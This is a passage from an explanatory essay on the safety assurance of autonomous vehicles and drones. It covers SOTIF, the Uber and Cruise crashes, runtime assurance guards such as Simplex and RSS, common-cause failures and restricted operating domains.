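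Another weakness of the 37 types is that they come from 5.9 million crashes involving human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that these crashes are a good guide to how machines fail.

### Harm without a malfunction

The car industry's main safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, such as a short circuit or a software bug. But a camera that works perfectly can still fail to show a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It addresses harm that occurs because a function was inadequately specified or reached its performance limits. It also covers misuse that developers can reasonably foresee.

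The standard sorts driving situations into four areas.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car handles a situation that engineers have examined | Engineers know that a situation, such as low sun, defeats the car |
| **Unknown** | The car would handle a situation that nobody has considered | The car would cause harm in a situation that nobody has considered |

Developers have to make the sets of known and unknown unsafe situations acceptably small. For a known unsafe situation, they can improve the function or prevent the car from operating in those conditions. To find unknown ones, they drive, simulate and analyse until new problems are rare enough. Engineers can then work on the situations they have found.

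ISO 21448 removes the assumption that harm requires a fault, but developers can't use it to determine how much danger remains undiscovered. That depends on how the dangerous situations are distributed.

### Do rare situations thin out?

In two hypothetical cities, a car meets a situation it can't handle once every 10,000 miles. The first city has 100 kinds of such situations, each occurring once in a million miles. The second has a million kinds, each occurring once in ten billion miles. In each city, the developers test for five million miles, encounter about 500 problems and fix every kind they have seen.

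In the first city, each kind of problem has turned up five times on average, and the chance that a given kind has not appeared is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7 percent. The repairs therefore remove more than 99 percent of the problems. In the second city, almost all of the 500 problems are of different kinds, so about 999,500 kinds remain after the repairs, and the failure rate falls by 0.05 percent.

Bloomfield and Rushby believe that difficult cases on real roads do not "thin out" as engineers consider more of them, and that the distributions seem to have "fat tails", meaning that very rare events together account for a large share of the total. This is a judgement, not a measurement. The true distribution is probably a mixture of cases common enough to learn from, such as roadworks and cyclists, and cases that are too rare, such as a sofa falling off a lorry in fog.

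Developers can estimate which city they are in with a rule that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The rule is that the chance of the next problem being of a new kind is roughly the share of problems so far whose kind has occurred exactly once. That share is about 3 out of 500 in the first city and nearly all of the problems in the second. However, the estimate depends on how finely engineers divide problems into kinds, and on whether a repair for one kind also helps with similar kinds. A network that learned to avoid large objects of every type would not need separate examples of each piece of furniture, so better generalisation could make the second city more like the first.

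### Robust and wrong

Much research on learned perception concerns robustness, which means that a small change to the input does not change the output. Formally, a classifier f is robust at an image x if

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ no larger than ε,

where ε is a chosen limit. Many networks fail this test. Researchers have altered images in ways that people cannot see and made classifiers give absurd answers, and small stickers on a real traffic sign can have the same effect.

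Robustness is desirable, but Bloomfield and Rushby stress that a car needs accuracy. A proof of robustness shows that all images very close to a given image get the same label, but not that the label is correct. A network that reported "no pedestrian" for every image would be perfectly robust, but a car that relied on it would kill people. Bloomfield and Rushby add that methods for guaranteeing robustness have so far worked only on fairly simple systems, not on the object detector of a driverless car.

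### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection tries to identify when a network may be unreliable by flagging inputs that differ from its training data, so that the car can slow down or stop. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes several kinds of situations that a network may not handle reliably, and illustrates them with a traffic sign detector in a car built for Europe.

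A car designed to drive in Europe may fail to recognize a road sign for three reasons. The sign may be Chinese, which puts it outside the car's operational design domain. It may be a European sign that is inside the domain but so rare that the network saw too few examples to learn it. Or it may be well represented in the training data, but the network still didn't learn it because developers chose the training settings that gave the best average score. Checking that the car is in Europe would catch only the first case.

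The inputs to a network can also change after it is trained. Hodge and colleagues describe covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while the correct label for each input, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, a network trained on daytime images may be used at night, when people look different but should still be labelled as people. A blurred camera or heavier rain than the designers expected has a similar effect.

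A detector of unfamiliar inputs can warn of such changes even if nobody has listed them, so it is more useful in an open environment than a fixed catalogue. But unfamiliarity is an imperfect sign of error, because a network may misread a scene that looks ordinary or correctly handle a strange one.

False alarms are a further problem. Suppose one image in 100,000 is dangerously unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. At ten images a second, it would raise about 360 false alarms an hour and one genuine alarm every three hours, so roughly one alarm in 1,000 would be real. Developers can require several alarms in a row before the car reacts, but this delays the reaction.

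The car also needs a safe response to anything it can't identify. In two well-documented accidents, driverless cars detected something they couldn't classify, and their designs handled it very differently.

### Tempe, 2018

The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, reported on the fatal Uber accident in Arizona, in which the car's software kept reclassifying a woman pushing a bicycle (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). The car was travelling in the right-hand lane at about 44 miles per hour, and the woman was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk. The table shows how the software classified her and where it expected her to go.

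| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
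| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions. Without that record it could not measure her movement, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would follow the traffic lane, as it usually did for a vehicle or bicycle in one. That was also wrong, so a steadier label would not have been enough. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and the NTSB found that its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

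The software labeled objects it could not identify as "other". It assigned them no goal and ignored them unless they were directly in the way. In effect, the car had detected an unfamiliar object and treated it as harmless.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the car planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software recognised an emergency. Uber had programmed it to do nothing for the first second of an emergency, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. After that second, the car was allowed to brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision completely. It couldn't, so 0.2 seconds before impact it sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

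The police determined that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. By a rough calculation, if it had started braking this hard 0.3 seconds after the software recognised the emergency, it would have slowed to about 20 miles per hour by the time of impact.

Uber's car recorded no sensor or system failure during the trip. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the inattention of the human operator, who was looking at her phone, and that Uber's inadequate risk assessment contributed. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

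This accident is good evidence that a car can kill someone while working as designed, but weaker evidence that engineers cannot list every hazard. People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, and an ordinary hazard analysis would have included them. According to Fortune (2019), the Uber unit that tested the cars had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have identified the woman correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

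### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi ran over and dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. This accident is closer to a situation that nobody had listed in advance. The investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator mainly covers what the company told officials and leaves the assessment of its cars' safety to engineers. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the technical events from an accompanying analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

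A robotaxi had been tracking a pedestrian for more than half a minute. She crossed its lane against the signal, and oncoming traffic then stopped her in front of a Nissan with a human driver. The robotaxi predicted 4.8 seconds before it hit her that her path and the Nissan's would meet, but its software did not consider collisions between other road users. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. About a second after the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi stopped tracking her reliably.

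She entered the car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, when she was 21.5 feet ahead and the car was travelling at 18.4 miles per hour. The car sent its braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 miles per hour. Exponent calculated that immediate braking would have avoided any contact.

The command came at that point because the software had detected something in the road and was programmed to treat an unidentified obstacle as though it might be a person. This rule was better than Uber's, but it took effect too late.

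The software then made its worst error by misclassifying the collision as a side impact. After a side impact, a car should clear the lane and reach a minimal risk condition, so the robotaxi set off towards the kerb a twentieth of a second after stopping, with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. A camera on its left side showed her legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car stopped because a wheel was slipping, and it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

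Exponent found no hardware or software failure, and Koopman attributes the accident to what ISO 21448 calls functional insufficiencies. Cruise still had to treat the behaviour as a defect. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles because a car might pull over after a collision when it should stay where it was.

Some of Cruise's staff thought it unrealistic to expect the car to keep track of a pedestrian in such an event, using the phrase "insane hypothetical". Bloomfield and Rushby similarly ask whether any set of tests would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels. But the car did not need a rule for this exact sequence. Koopman argues that after a probable collision with a pedestrian, it should have stayed still until a remote operator had assessed the scene. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known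 an impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

A general rule of this kind, unlike a list, covers situations nobody has thought of. But a car that waits after every slight bump will sometimes block traffic or an ambulance. Engineers can design guards that enforce such simple rules, but the guards must still detect that a collision has happened and identify what kind it was.

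### Common sense and end-to-end learning

Because rules are hard to write, some developers write fewer of them and use end-to-end learning, in which a single network turns sensor data directly into driving commands. Sifakis and Harel argued in 2022 that such systems cannot provide the guarantees a critical system needs, because nobody can explain their decisions or validate them rigorously. Even a relative proof is impossible, since there is no separate planning component to verify. They recommended combining learned perception with conventional decision-making and accepting some loss of performance.

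They also argued that people handle rare events with the help of common sense, which depends on a model of the world built up from birth, while a neural network works only upwards from the data. A driver who saw a pedestrian disappear in front of a Nissan would know that the pedestrian must still be nearby.

Vision-language-action models, a newer type of driving system, weaken the second argument more than the first. They take in camera images and written instructions, and produce driving commands with an explanation in words. Because they build on language models, they can apply general knowledge about people and traffic to scenes missing from their driving data. In 2022 Sifakis and Harel cited slow progress in analysing the meaning of language as a sign of how hard common sense would be, but language models have since made that evidence out of date.

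There has been less progress in guaranteeing that autonomous driving systems are safe. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, report that vision-language-action (VLA) models perform well on predefined routes in a popular simulator and that their explanations can make passengers feel safer. However, a plausible explanation doesn't prove that the car braked for the stated reason, and the underlying network is as opaque as before.

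Passenger instructions also introduce a new hazard, because a passenger may tell the car to reverse when a child is behind it or to overtake when there isn't room. The car has to refuse dangerous instructions and follow safe ones. Yu and colleagues found that earlier methods for arguing that a learned driving system is safe do not cover this. They extended a standard hazard analysis to nine driving situations, such as changing lanes and reversing, and examined what a dangerous instruction could do in each.

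This is a sensible start, but it brings back the problem of enumeration, since passengers can phrase an instruction in any number of ways and the right answer depends on the scene. Yu and colleagues applied their method to SimLingo, a camera-based driving model, in the CARLA simulator, where the other vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly. Their safety argument covers only those conditions, not real streets.

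## How can a system be safe when its learned parts cannot be trusted?

Engineers can't fully specify a neural network or find its faults by inspection, but they can limit the damage it does. They add a simpler component that monitors the machine while it runs and overrides the network before an accident becomes unavoidable. Sifakis and Harel see a trend towards this approach, known as runtime assurance, and away from trying to make the design correct in advance. Runtime assurance is attractive because engineers have to prove properties of the simple component rather than the network.

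*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which the untrusted component was a person. A student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft radioed three times to order a recovery. At about the time of the third call, the automatic ground collision avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system only had to calculate that the aircraft was about to hit the ground and carry out one fixed manoeuvre, whatever the reason for the dive.

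### Guard, switch and backup controller

In each cycle, an autonomous machine's untrusted controller proposes a command, such as an acceleration or a steering angle. The guard predicts where the command would take the machine and checks the prediction against properties that engineers have stated in advance, such as a minimum height or distance. A switch passes the command on unchanged if the properties hold, and otherwise connects the backup controller, which performs a simple maneuver that engineers have already verified, such as braking in a straight line. When the machine is well within its limits again, the guard can return control to the untrusted controller.

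Handing control back to the network can also cause trouble. Suppose a car's guard takes over when the gap to the car in front falls below 40 metres and hands back control as soon as the gap exceeds 40. If the network speeds up again each time, the two controllers could alternate several times a second. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues warn designers about such rapid switching. One remedy is to hand back control only at 50 metres, or only after the gap has been safe for several seconds.

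Some guards are filters that change the proposed command only as much as safety requires, instead of switching controllers. If a network commands strong acceleration, for example, the filter may reduce it to gentle acceleration. Hobbs and colleagues include these filters in runtime assurance because one part of the system is still responsible for performance and another for safety.

### From Simplex to an aviation standard

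One approach is to let untrusted software control the machine while a trusted controller stands by. It goes back to the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha developed to make software upgrades safe. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) explain in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* that factories and armed forces kept outdated software because a faulty upgrade could stop a plant or cause a disaster. Majority voting among several computers did not help. If engineers upgraded a minority of the computers, the old majority outvoted them, and if they upgraded the majority, a bug could bring down the whole system. In one demonstration of Simplex, a computer balanced an upright pendulum while audience members rewrote its control software and inserted any bugs they liked. They could improve the pendulum's performance but not degrade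 it.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They can run the fast program, allow it only to rearrange the items, and check that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, they use the slow program. The output is correct whatever the fast program does. Checking a million items takes about a million comparisons, while sorting them with a simple verified method such as bubble sort can take 500 billion.

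A guard usually can't tell whether a steering command is correct in this sense. It can only check whether the backup controller could still recover afterwards. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions the secondary controller can handle.

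Sha also says engineers must verify that faults in the untrusted software cannot corrupt the guard or the backup controller, and that both run on time and work correctly despite those faults. Even a correct guard can fail if the network overwrites its memory or takes up all the processor's time.

Aviation has turned this design into a standard. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which updates a 2017 edition and was written mainly with drones in mind, presents runtime assurance as an alternative to proving in advance that a complex function is safe. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, the guard, switch and backup controller must meet the level of rigour that the untrusted function would otherwise have needed. The aircraft may operate only in conditions for which designers have provided a guard that can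 detect the function's misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe.

Test mileage loses much of its value whenever the software changes. This arrangement eases that problem because engineers can update the network without repeating the proof about the guard. But the proof covers only the properties that the guard checks. If a drone's guard enforces only a height limit, a bad update can still make the drone drop its cargo on someone.

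### Before the last recoverable moment

A guard that waits for a violation is too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, so it still satisfies the requirement, but no controller can save it. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains all states that satisfy the requirement now, from a smaller safe set S. A state x belongs to S only if the machine can stay there:

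if x(t₀) is in S, then x(t) is in S for all t ≥ t₀.

The guard has to keep the machine inside S, and the size of S depends on the backup controller. For a car that brakes in a straight line, the distance needed to stop is

v × t + v² / (2b),

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and b the deceleration. At 100 miles per hour (44.7 metres per second), with a delay of 0.4 seconds and a deceleration of 8 m/s², this comes to 143 metres. On a wet road where the car manages only 4 m/s², it comes to 268 metres, so a guard designed for dry roads would act 125 metres too late.

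The guard must also allow for the distance the car travels between checks, which is 4.5 metres if it checks ten times a second. It should therefore approve a command only if the car could still stop after carrying it out until the next check. If the car starts in a safe state and every approved command leaves it in one, it never leaves S, however bad the network's proposals are.

Engineers can add margins for wet roads, worn brakes and slow sensors, but each margin makes the guard intervene earlier. A guard designed for a wet road at all times would often brake on dry days when the network was already handling the situation safely.

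### A drone inside a fence

Runtime assurance works best when the guard can measure everything it needs without machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a defined block of airspace, known as a geofence. A conventional navigation system determines the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system turns it back if it comes too close to the boundary.

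Suppose a fixed-wing drone flies straight at the fence at 20 metres per second. Its position may be wrong by 5 metres, and it travels 10 metres in the half second before it starts to turn. In a level turn with a bank angle of 30 degrees, the radius is

v² / (g × tan 30°) = 400 / (9.81 × 0.577) ≈ 71 metres,

which is also how much further it advances before flying parallel to the fence. The guard must act at least 86 metres from the boundary. If a wind of 10 metres per second is blowing towards the fence, the distance increases to about 155 metres.

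An engineer can check every number in this calculation. The network may plan the route, recognise landing sites and avoid birds, but its mistakes cannot take the drone across the fence. The German Aerospace Center used a geofence of this kind in ALAADy, a study of low-altitude cargo flights over unpopulated land. If the aircraft violates the geofence, the guard ends the flight before the aircraft can reach a populated area.

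The guard still depends on assumptions that may not hold. Satellite positioning can fail, and the wind can exceed the design limit. These familiar problems have conventional solutions, such as a second navigation system or a ban on flying in strong winds.

### A safe following distance

A car's guard has to deal with other road users as well as a fixed boundary. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed rules for this called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They worked at Mobileye, which develops driver assistance and self-driving technology. Their rules formalise the legal duty of care, and the simplest one concerns a car following another in the same lane.

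In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as the rules assume it can. The rear car accelerates throughout its response time ρ and then brakes only moderately. To avoid a collision, the gap must be at least

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + ρa)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max),

or zero if this is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration, b_min is the least braking it must apply and b_max is the most braking it expects from the front car. The table shows the calculation for two cars at 20 metres per second, about 45 miles per hour, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s².

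| Part of the formula | Distance |
|---|---|
| Rear car's travel during the response time, at its current speed | 10.0 m |
| Extra travel because it may be accelerating | 0.3 m |
| Rear car's braking distance from 21 m/s | 55.1 m |
| Front car's braking distance, which is subtracted | −25.0 m |
| Minimum safe gap | 40.4 m |

If the gap falls below 40 metres, the rear car must brake at 4 m/s² or more after its response time, until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous movement, to repeat the proof for motion along a lane. Its method also transfers the proof from the mathematical model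 to executable code.

The safe gap depends on the assumed values. If the rear car is required to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the gap shrinks to 22 metres. If the front car might stop instantly, for example by hitting something, the gap grows to 65 metres. If the guard assumes the front car can brake at no more than 8 m/s² but it brakes at 10, the rear car could hit it at up to about 14 miles per hour. Mobileye's researchers want regulators to set these values, because very cautious ones would obstruct traffic.

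RSS also defines safety in terms of responsibility. A car hemmed in on a motorway can't prevent other cars from swerving into it, so the rules only ensure that it doesn't cause a collision. A fleet that follows RSS perfectly could therefore still be involved in fatal collisions. For example, if a pedestrian steps out against a red light when a car is already too close to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS, though it must still avoid the accident if it can do so without causing another.

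### When perception misses the other car

The formula needs the front car's speed and distance, which usually come from the same learned perception system that the network uses to plan. If this system doesn't detect the front car, the guard has no gap to compare with 40 metres, so it approves the command to continue. The car then hits the one in front, even though the proof is still valid and the software has no bug.

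The check also fails if perception detects an obstacle too late. At 20 metres per second, the required gap to a stationary lorry is 65 metres. If perception first detects the lorry at 30 metres, the car covers 10 metres in the half second before it brakes. Even if it then brakes at 8 m/s², it hits the lorry at 20 miles per hour.

Bloomfield and Rushby criticise RSS and similar proposals because the guard protects against bad planning but not bad perception. Both accidents described earlier, Uber's in Tempe and Cruise's in San Francisco, involved perception errors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on redundant sensing, with at least two independent subsystems to detect any object. They calculate that about 10⁵ hours of recorded driving would be enough to support a rate of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour.

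### Guards with their own perception

A guard can avoid the network's blind spots by using simpler perception of its own. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on a guard that groups lidar measurements into obstacles with a conventional algorithm. It doesn't try to classify what it detects. The algorithm's geometry guarantees that it detects any obstacle at distance x whose height h satisfies

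h ≥ kx + c,

where k and c depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. More distant obstacles have to be taller.

This guarantee implies a maximum speed. If k were 0.01 and c were 0.2 metres, for example, the guard would detect an object 70 centimetres high at up to 50 metres. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² after a half-second delay could stop in that distance from 55 miles per hour. A person lying in the road may be only 30 centimetres high, which reduces the range to 10 metres and the maximum speed to 21 miles per hour. Engineers still have to decide which obstacles the mathematical guarantee must cover.

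In the original design, the guard could only trigger a full stop. Bansal and colleagues changed it so that the guard first sends the violated limits back to the network, which then produces a new plan. The guard stops the car only if the new plan also fails the check. They prove that this keeps the original guarantee as long as the check is sound and a safe action is always available. They also derive conditions under which the guard may use the network's lane detection, although safety standards normally prohibit a guard from relying on learned components.

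Many ordinary cars already have a simple guard of this type, automatic emergency braking, although some versions use learned perception. A US rule will require it on all new cars and light trucks by September 2029. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which existing systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but not at all effective against side collisions at junctions. A guard that only brakes for obstacles ahead does not protect against many other hazards.

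### What each design can assure

Bloomfield and Rushby compare designs by whether engineers can justify a strong safety claim for the whole system. The table summarises their assessments.

| Design | Strong assurance? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learned perception and planning without a guard | No | Nothing checks the network |
| The same, with a conventional backup guard | Yes | The guard doesn't need the network, but its interventions are crude |
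| A guard for commands that shares the network's perception | No | One perception error defeats both |
| The command guard and the backup guard together | Yes | The command guard makes crude interventions rarer |
| A command guard with its own learned perception | No | Engineers can't assure either perception system |
| Two learned perception systems that contribute to one model of the surroundings | Weak only | The claim depends on the two systems failing differently |
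| The same two perception systems, with a command guard and a backup guard | Yes | The backup supports the claim and rarely has to act |

They also propose a version with several backup guards, chosen according to the operating conditions.

Every "yes" in the table depends on a backup guard that doesn't use machine learning, and applies only to the hazards that guard covers. For a geofenced drone, the hazard the guard covers may be the only one that matters. A driverless car with an emergency brake would have strong assurance against some collisions and much weaker assurance against the rest. A design with a "no", such as a car without an assured guard, may still have an excellent record.

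The middle layer makes the backup tolerable to passengers and other drivers. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, a car's main system identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The backup guard can't classify the object, so it brakes hard at the last moment. The middle layer, a safety system with separate perception, would also have detected an unknown object, but early enough to change lanes.

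### Do two systems fail independently?

Combining two imperfect systems seems to give very high reliability at low cost. If each fails once in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, they fail together with probability

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸.

But suppose that 1 percent of each system's failures have a cause that affects both, such as fog, a shared power supply or the same mislabelled training images. These common-cause failures occur with probability

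0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶,

which is 100 times the original estimate. A third system with the same weakness would barely help, because the shared cause would disable it too.

Two systems that share no components can also fail together, because some scenes are hard for any system to interpret. Suppose one scene in 1,000 is difficult, and each system fails in 10 percent of difficult scenes and never in easy ones. Each system then has a failure rate of 10⁻⁴. Even if their failures within difficult scenes are independent, both fail with probability 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵, which is 1,000 times the 10⁻⁸ obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates.

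The same objection applies to Mobileye's figure of 10⁵ hours. Two independent subsystems, each with a 1 in 32,000 chance of failing in a given hour, would both fail in the same hour with a probability of 10⁻⁹. Dividing three by the failure rate gives about 95,000 hours without a failure to support the claim for each subsystem. But if 1 percent of failures had a common cause, the combined rate would be about 3 × 10⁻⁷, or 300 times the target. Testing the combination directly would take three billion hours.

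Bloomfield and Rushby accept that diverse systems are generally more reliable than single ones and that groups of perception systems outperform their individual members, but they doubt that anyone can show how large the benefit is in a particular case. Tests can support modest confidence that the systems fail independently, or reveal that they don't, but they can't establish independence firmly enough to justify multiplying the systems' failure probabilities.

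### Control, limitation and shutdown

Nuclear power plants use three diverse systems to manage a reactor. The control system runs the reactor efficiently. If conditions drift towards the edge of a safe range, a limitation system corrects them while the reactor keeps running. If that fails, a simple shutdown system stops the reactor. Engineers design all three carefully, but they base the strong, final safety claim on the shutdown system rather than on diversity.

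Suppose the control system allows ten dangerous drifts a year, the limitation system corrects 99 percent of them and the shutdown system fails once in 10,000 demands. Without the limitation system, the plant would have ten emergency shutdowns a year and a dangerous failure every 1,000 years on average. With it, the plant would have one emergency shutdown every ten years and a dangerous failure every 100,000 years. The reduction in dangerous failures is less certain than the reduction in shutdowns, because a disturbance that the limitation system fails to correct may also be harder for the shutdown system to handle. Operators still benefit from the limitation system, since emergency shutdowns are disruptive and expensive.

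Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a similar layered design for cars, with a main driving system, a separate learned safety system and a conventional emergency brake. This design would work less well in a car than in a reactor, because a reactor's shutdown system measures quantities such as temperature and pressure, while a car's emergency braking system has to determine when braking is the right response.

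### Why a moving machine can't just switch off

Some machines are fail-safe, meaning they do no damage when they fail. A lift that loses power stays where it is. A moving car is not fail-safe, because if its computer switches off at 70 miles per hour, the car continues down the road without steering. Even a reactor can need expert operators as well as automatic equipment to shut down completely. Sha and colleagues gave Simplex a separate safety controller for machines that are not fail-safe, such as moving vehicles.

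A moving machine has to reach a minimal risk condition, and it needs working parts to get there. A car at 30 metres per second that brakes gently at 3 m/s² takes ten seconds and 150 metres to stop. Throughout that time it needs brakes, steering, electrical power and enough perception to avoid other vehicles. Its designers have to ensure that the fault that triggers the stop doesn't disable any of these.

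The longer a backup has to work, the more reliable it must be. If a backup computer fails once in 10,000 hours, the chance that it fails during a ten-second stop is about 3 in 10 million. An aircraft may be three hours from the nearest airport, and over that time the chance is 3 in 10,000, about 1,000 times higher. This is one reason airliners carry so much duplicate equipment. The Boeing 777's flight control system has three computers, each with three processing channels.

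The right minimal risk condition also depends on the situation. ALAADy's cargo aircraft can end its flight abruptly because nobody lives below. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a drone for inspecting underground mines, where a crash could cause a fire or an explosion. If the drone loses its signal, it must retrace its path without satellite positioning and land safely. A car should usually leave a busy lane, but it should stay still if there may be a person underneath, as the Cruise accident showed. A backup controller with only one response will therefore sometimes do the wrong thing, but a controller that chooses between several responses needs perception.

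### Assuring the learned parts themselves

Since perception limits most of these designs, many researchers work on making the learned parts themselves trustworthy. They write requirements for the network, collect training data that cover those requirements, test the trained network and try to prove properties of it. They argue against relying on guards mainly because better perception can let a system detect danger earlier and respond less abruptly. Bloomfield and Rushby consider both approaches worthwhile but doubt that work on the learned parts can yet support a strong safety claim.

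Proofs about many neural networks are possible because their neurons output either their input or zero. Once we fix which neurons output zero, the whole network becomes a linear function, which a computer can analyse exactly. However, a network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations to consider. Solvers such as Reluplex can rule out most combinations without examining them one by one, but Bansal and colleagues report that these methods still don't scale to the large networks in modern driving systems.

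Researchers have had some success with smaller problems. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables. Its developers verified parts of its overall behaviour and the networks that interpret its sonar images. Others have proved properties of lane detection. These results address perception more directly than proofs about planning software do, but a pipe on the seabed is much easier to define than a pedestrian. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, published in October 2026, still describes complete verification of realistic learned systems as out of reach and recommends runtime checks alongside testing and verification.

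Bloomfield and Rushby favour a design between the two approaches. Most perception software infers objects from sensor data. In their design, the software also uses its model of the surroundings to predict what the sensors should detect next. A large prediction error counts as a "surprise" and triggers a slower, more thorough analysis. For example, if a tracked car suddenly disappears, the analysis might suggest that a white lorry is hiding it against a pale sky. The software could then add the suspected lorry to the model and slow down. Bloomfield and Rushby expect this design to justify only modest confidence, enough to reduce the demands on a backup guard but not to replace it.

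Conventional software is easier to verify than learned components, and AI models can now write computer-checked proofs of a kind that used to take experts years. This makes verified guards less work to build, and could let engineers verify more capable ones, such as a guard that can steer around an obstacle as well as brake.

Guards don't remove the need for a specification. Engineers can prove that a guard sends a braking command within a tenth of a second whenever the lidar software reports an obstacle within 50 metres. But they can't prove that the car detects every child who runs into the road, because they still have no precise definition of a pedestrian.

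## How much do a restricted task and a human backup help?

Guards work only for hazards that engineers can define. Operators can also limit what a machine can do wrong by keeping it out of situations its designers cannot prepare it for, or by keeping a person available to help. Most autonomous systems in service depend on at least one of these methods.

### What a narrower domain removes

Narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) removes some hazards. A car that stays on streets with a 25 mph limit cannot be in a motorway pile-up. A narrower ODD also makes the remaining perception tasks easier to assure. With a half-second delay and braking at 8 m/s², a car needs 13 metres to stop from 25 mph and 77 metres from 70 mph. The slower car's developers only have to show that it detects pedestrians at about a sixth of the distance, where a person looks almost six times as tall in the camera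 image.

Sifakis and Harel add that a geofenced area is far more predictable and that its operator can install extra sensors there. They therefore see a large gap between Level 4, which allows such restrictions, and Level 5, which does not.

| | Driverless metro | Geofenced robotaxi | Car meant to drive anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get in the way | Almost nobody | Anyone on the chosen streets | Anyone |
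| What it must perceive | Mainly position, speed and door status | Road users, signals, roadworks | The same, with unfamiliar signs and no prepared map |
| What the operator can exclude | Nearly everything | Places, some roads and weather | Nothing |
| Usual safe response | Stop | Pull over and ask for help | Pull over, perhaps far from help |
| Where engineers can test it | On the whole network | On the streets it will serve | On a small sample of the world's roads |

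Lille in northern France has run metro trains without drivers since 1983. Doors along the platform edge keep people off the track, so the trains don't have to recognise passengers. Vancouver's SkyTrain has no such doors at most stations, and relies on sensors that stop the trains if something falls onto the track. Both systems use infrastructure to prevent collisions that a self-driving car has to avoid using learned perception. But a metro company has to build and maintain that infrastructure along every line, and cities can't use platform doors to keep pedestrians off ordinary roads.

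A geofence helps by limiting a robotaxi to streets that engineers can map and test on, but it doesn't control what happens there. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo, the largest American operator, was running in 15 US metropolitan areas by October 2026. As the company expanded, its cars kept encountering situations they weren't prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

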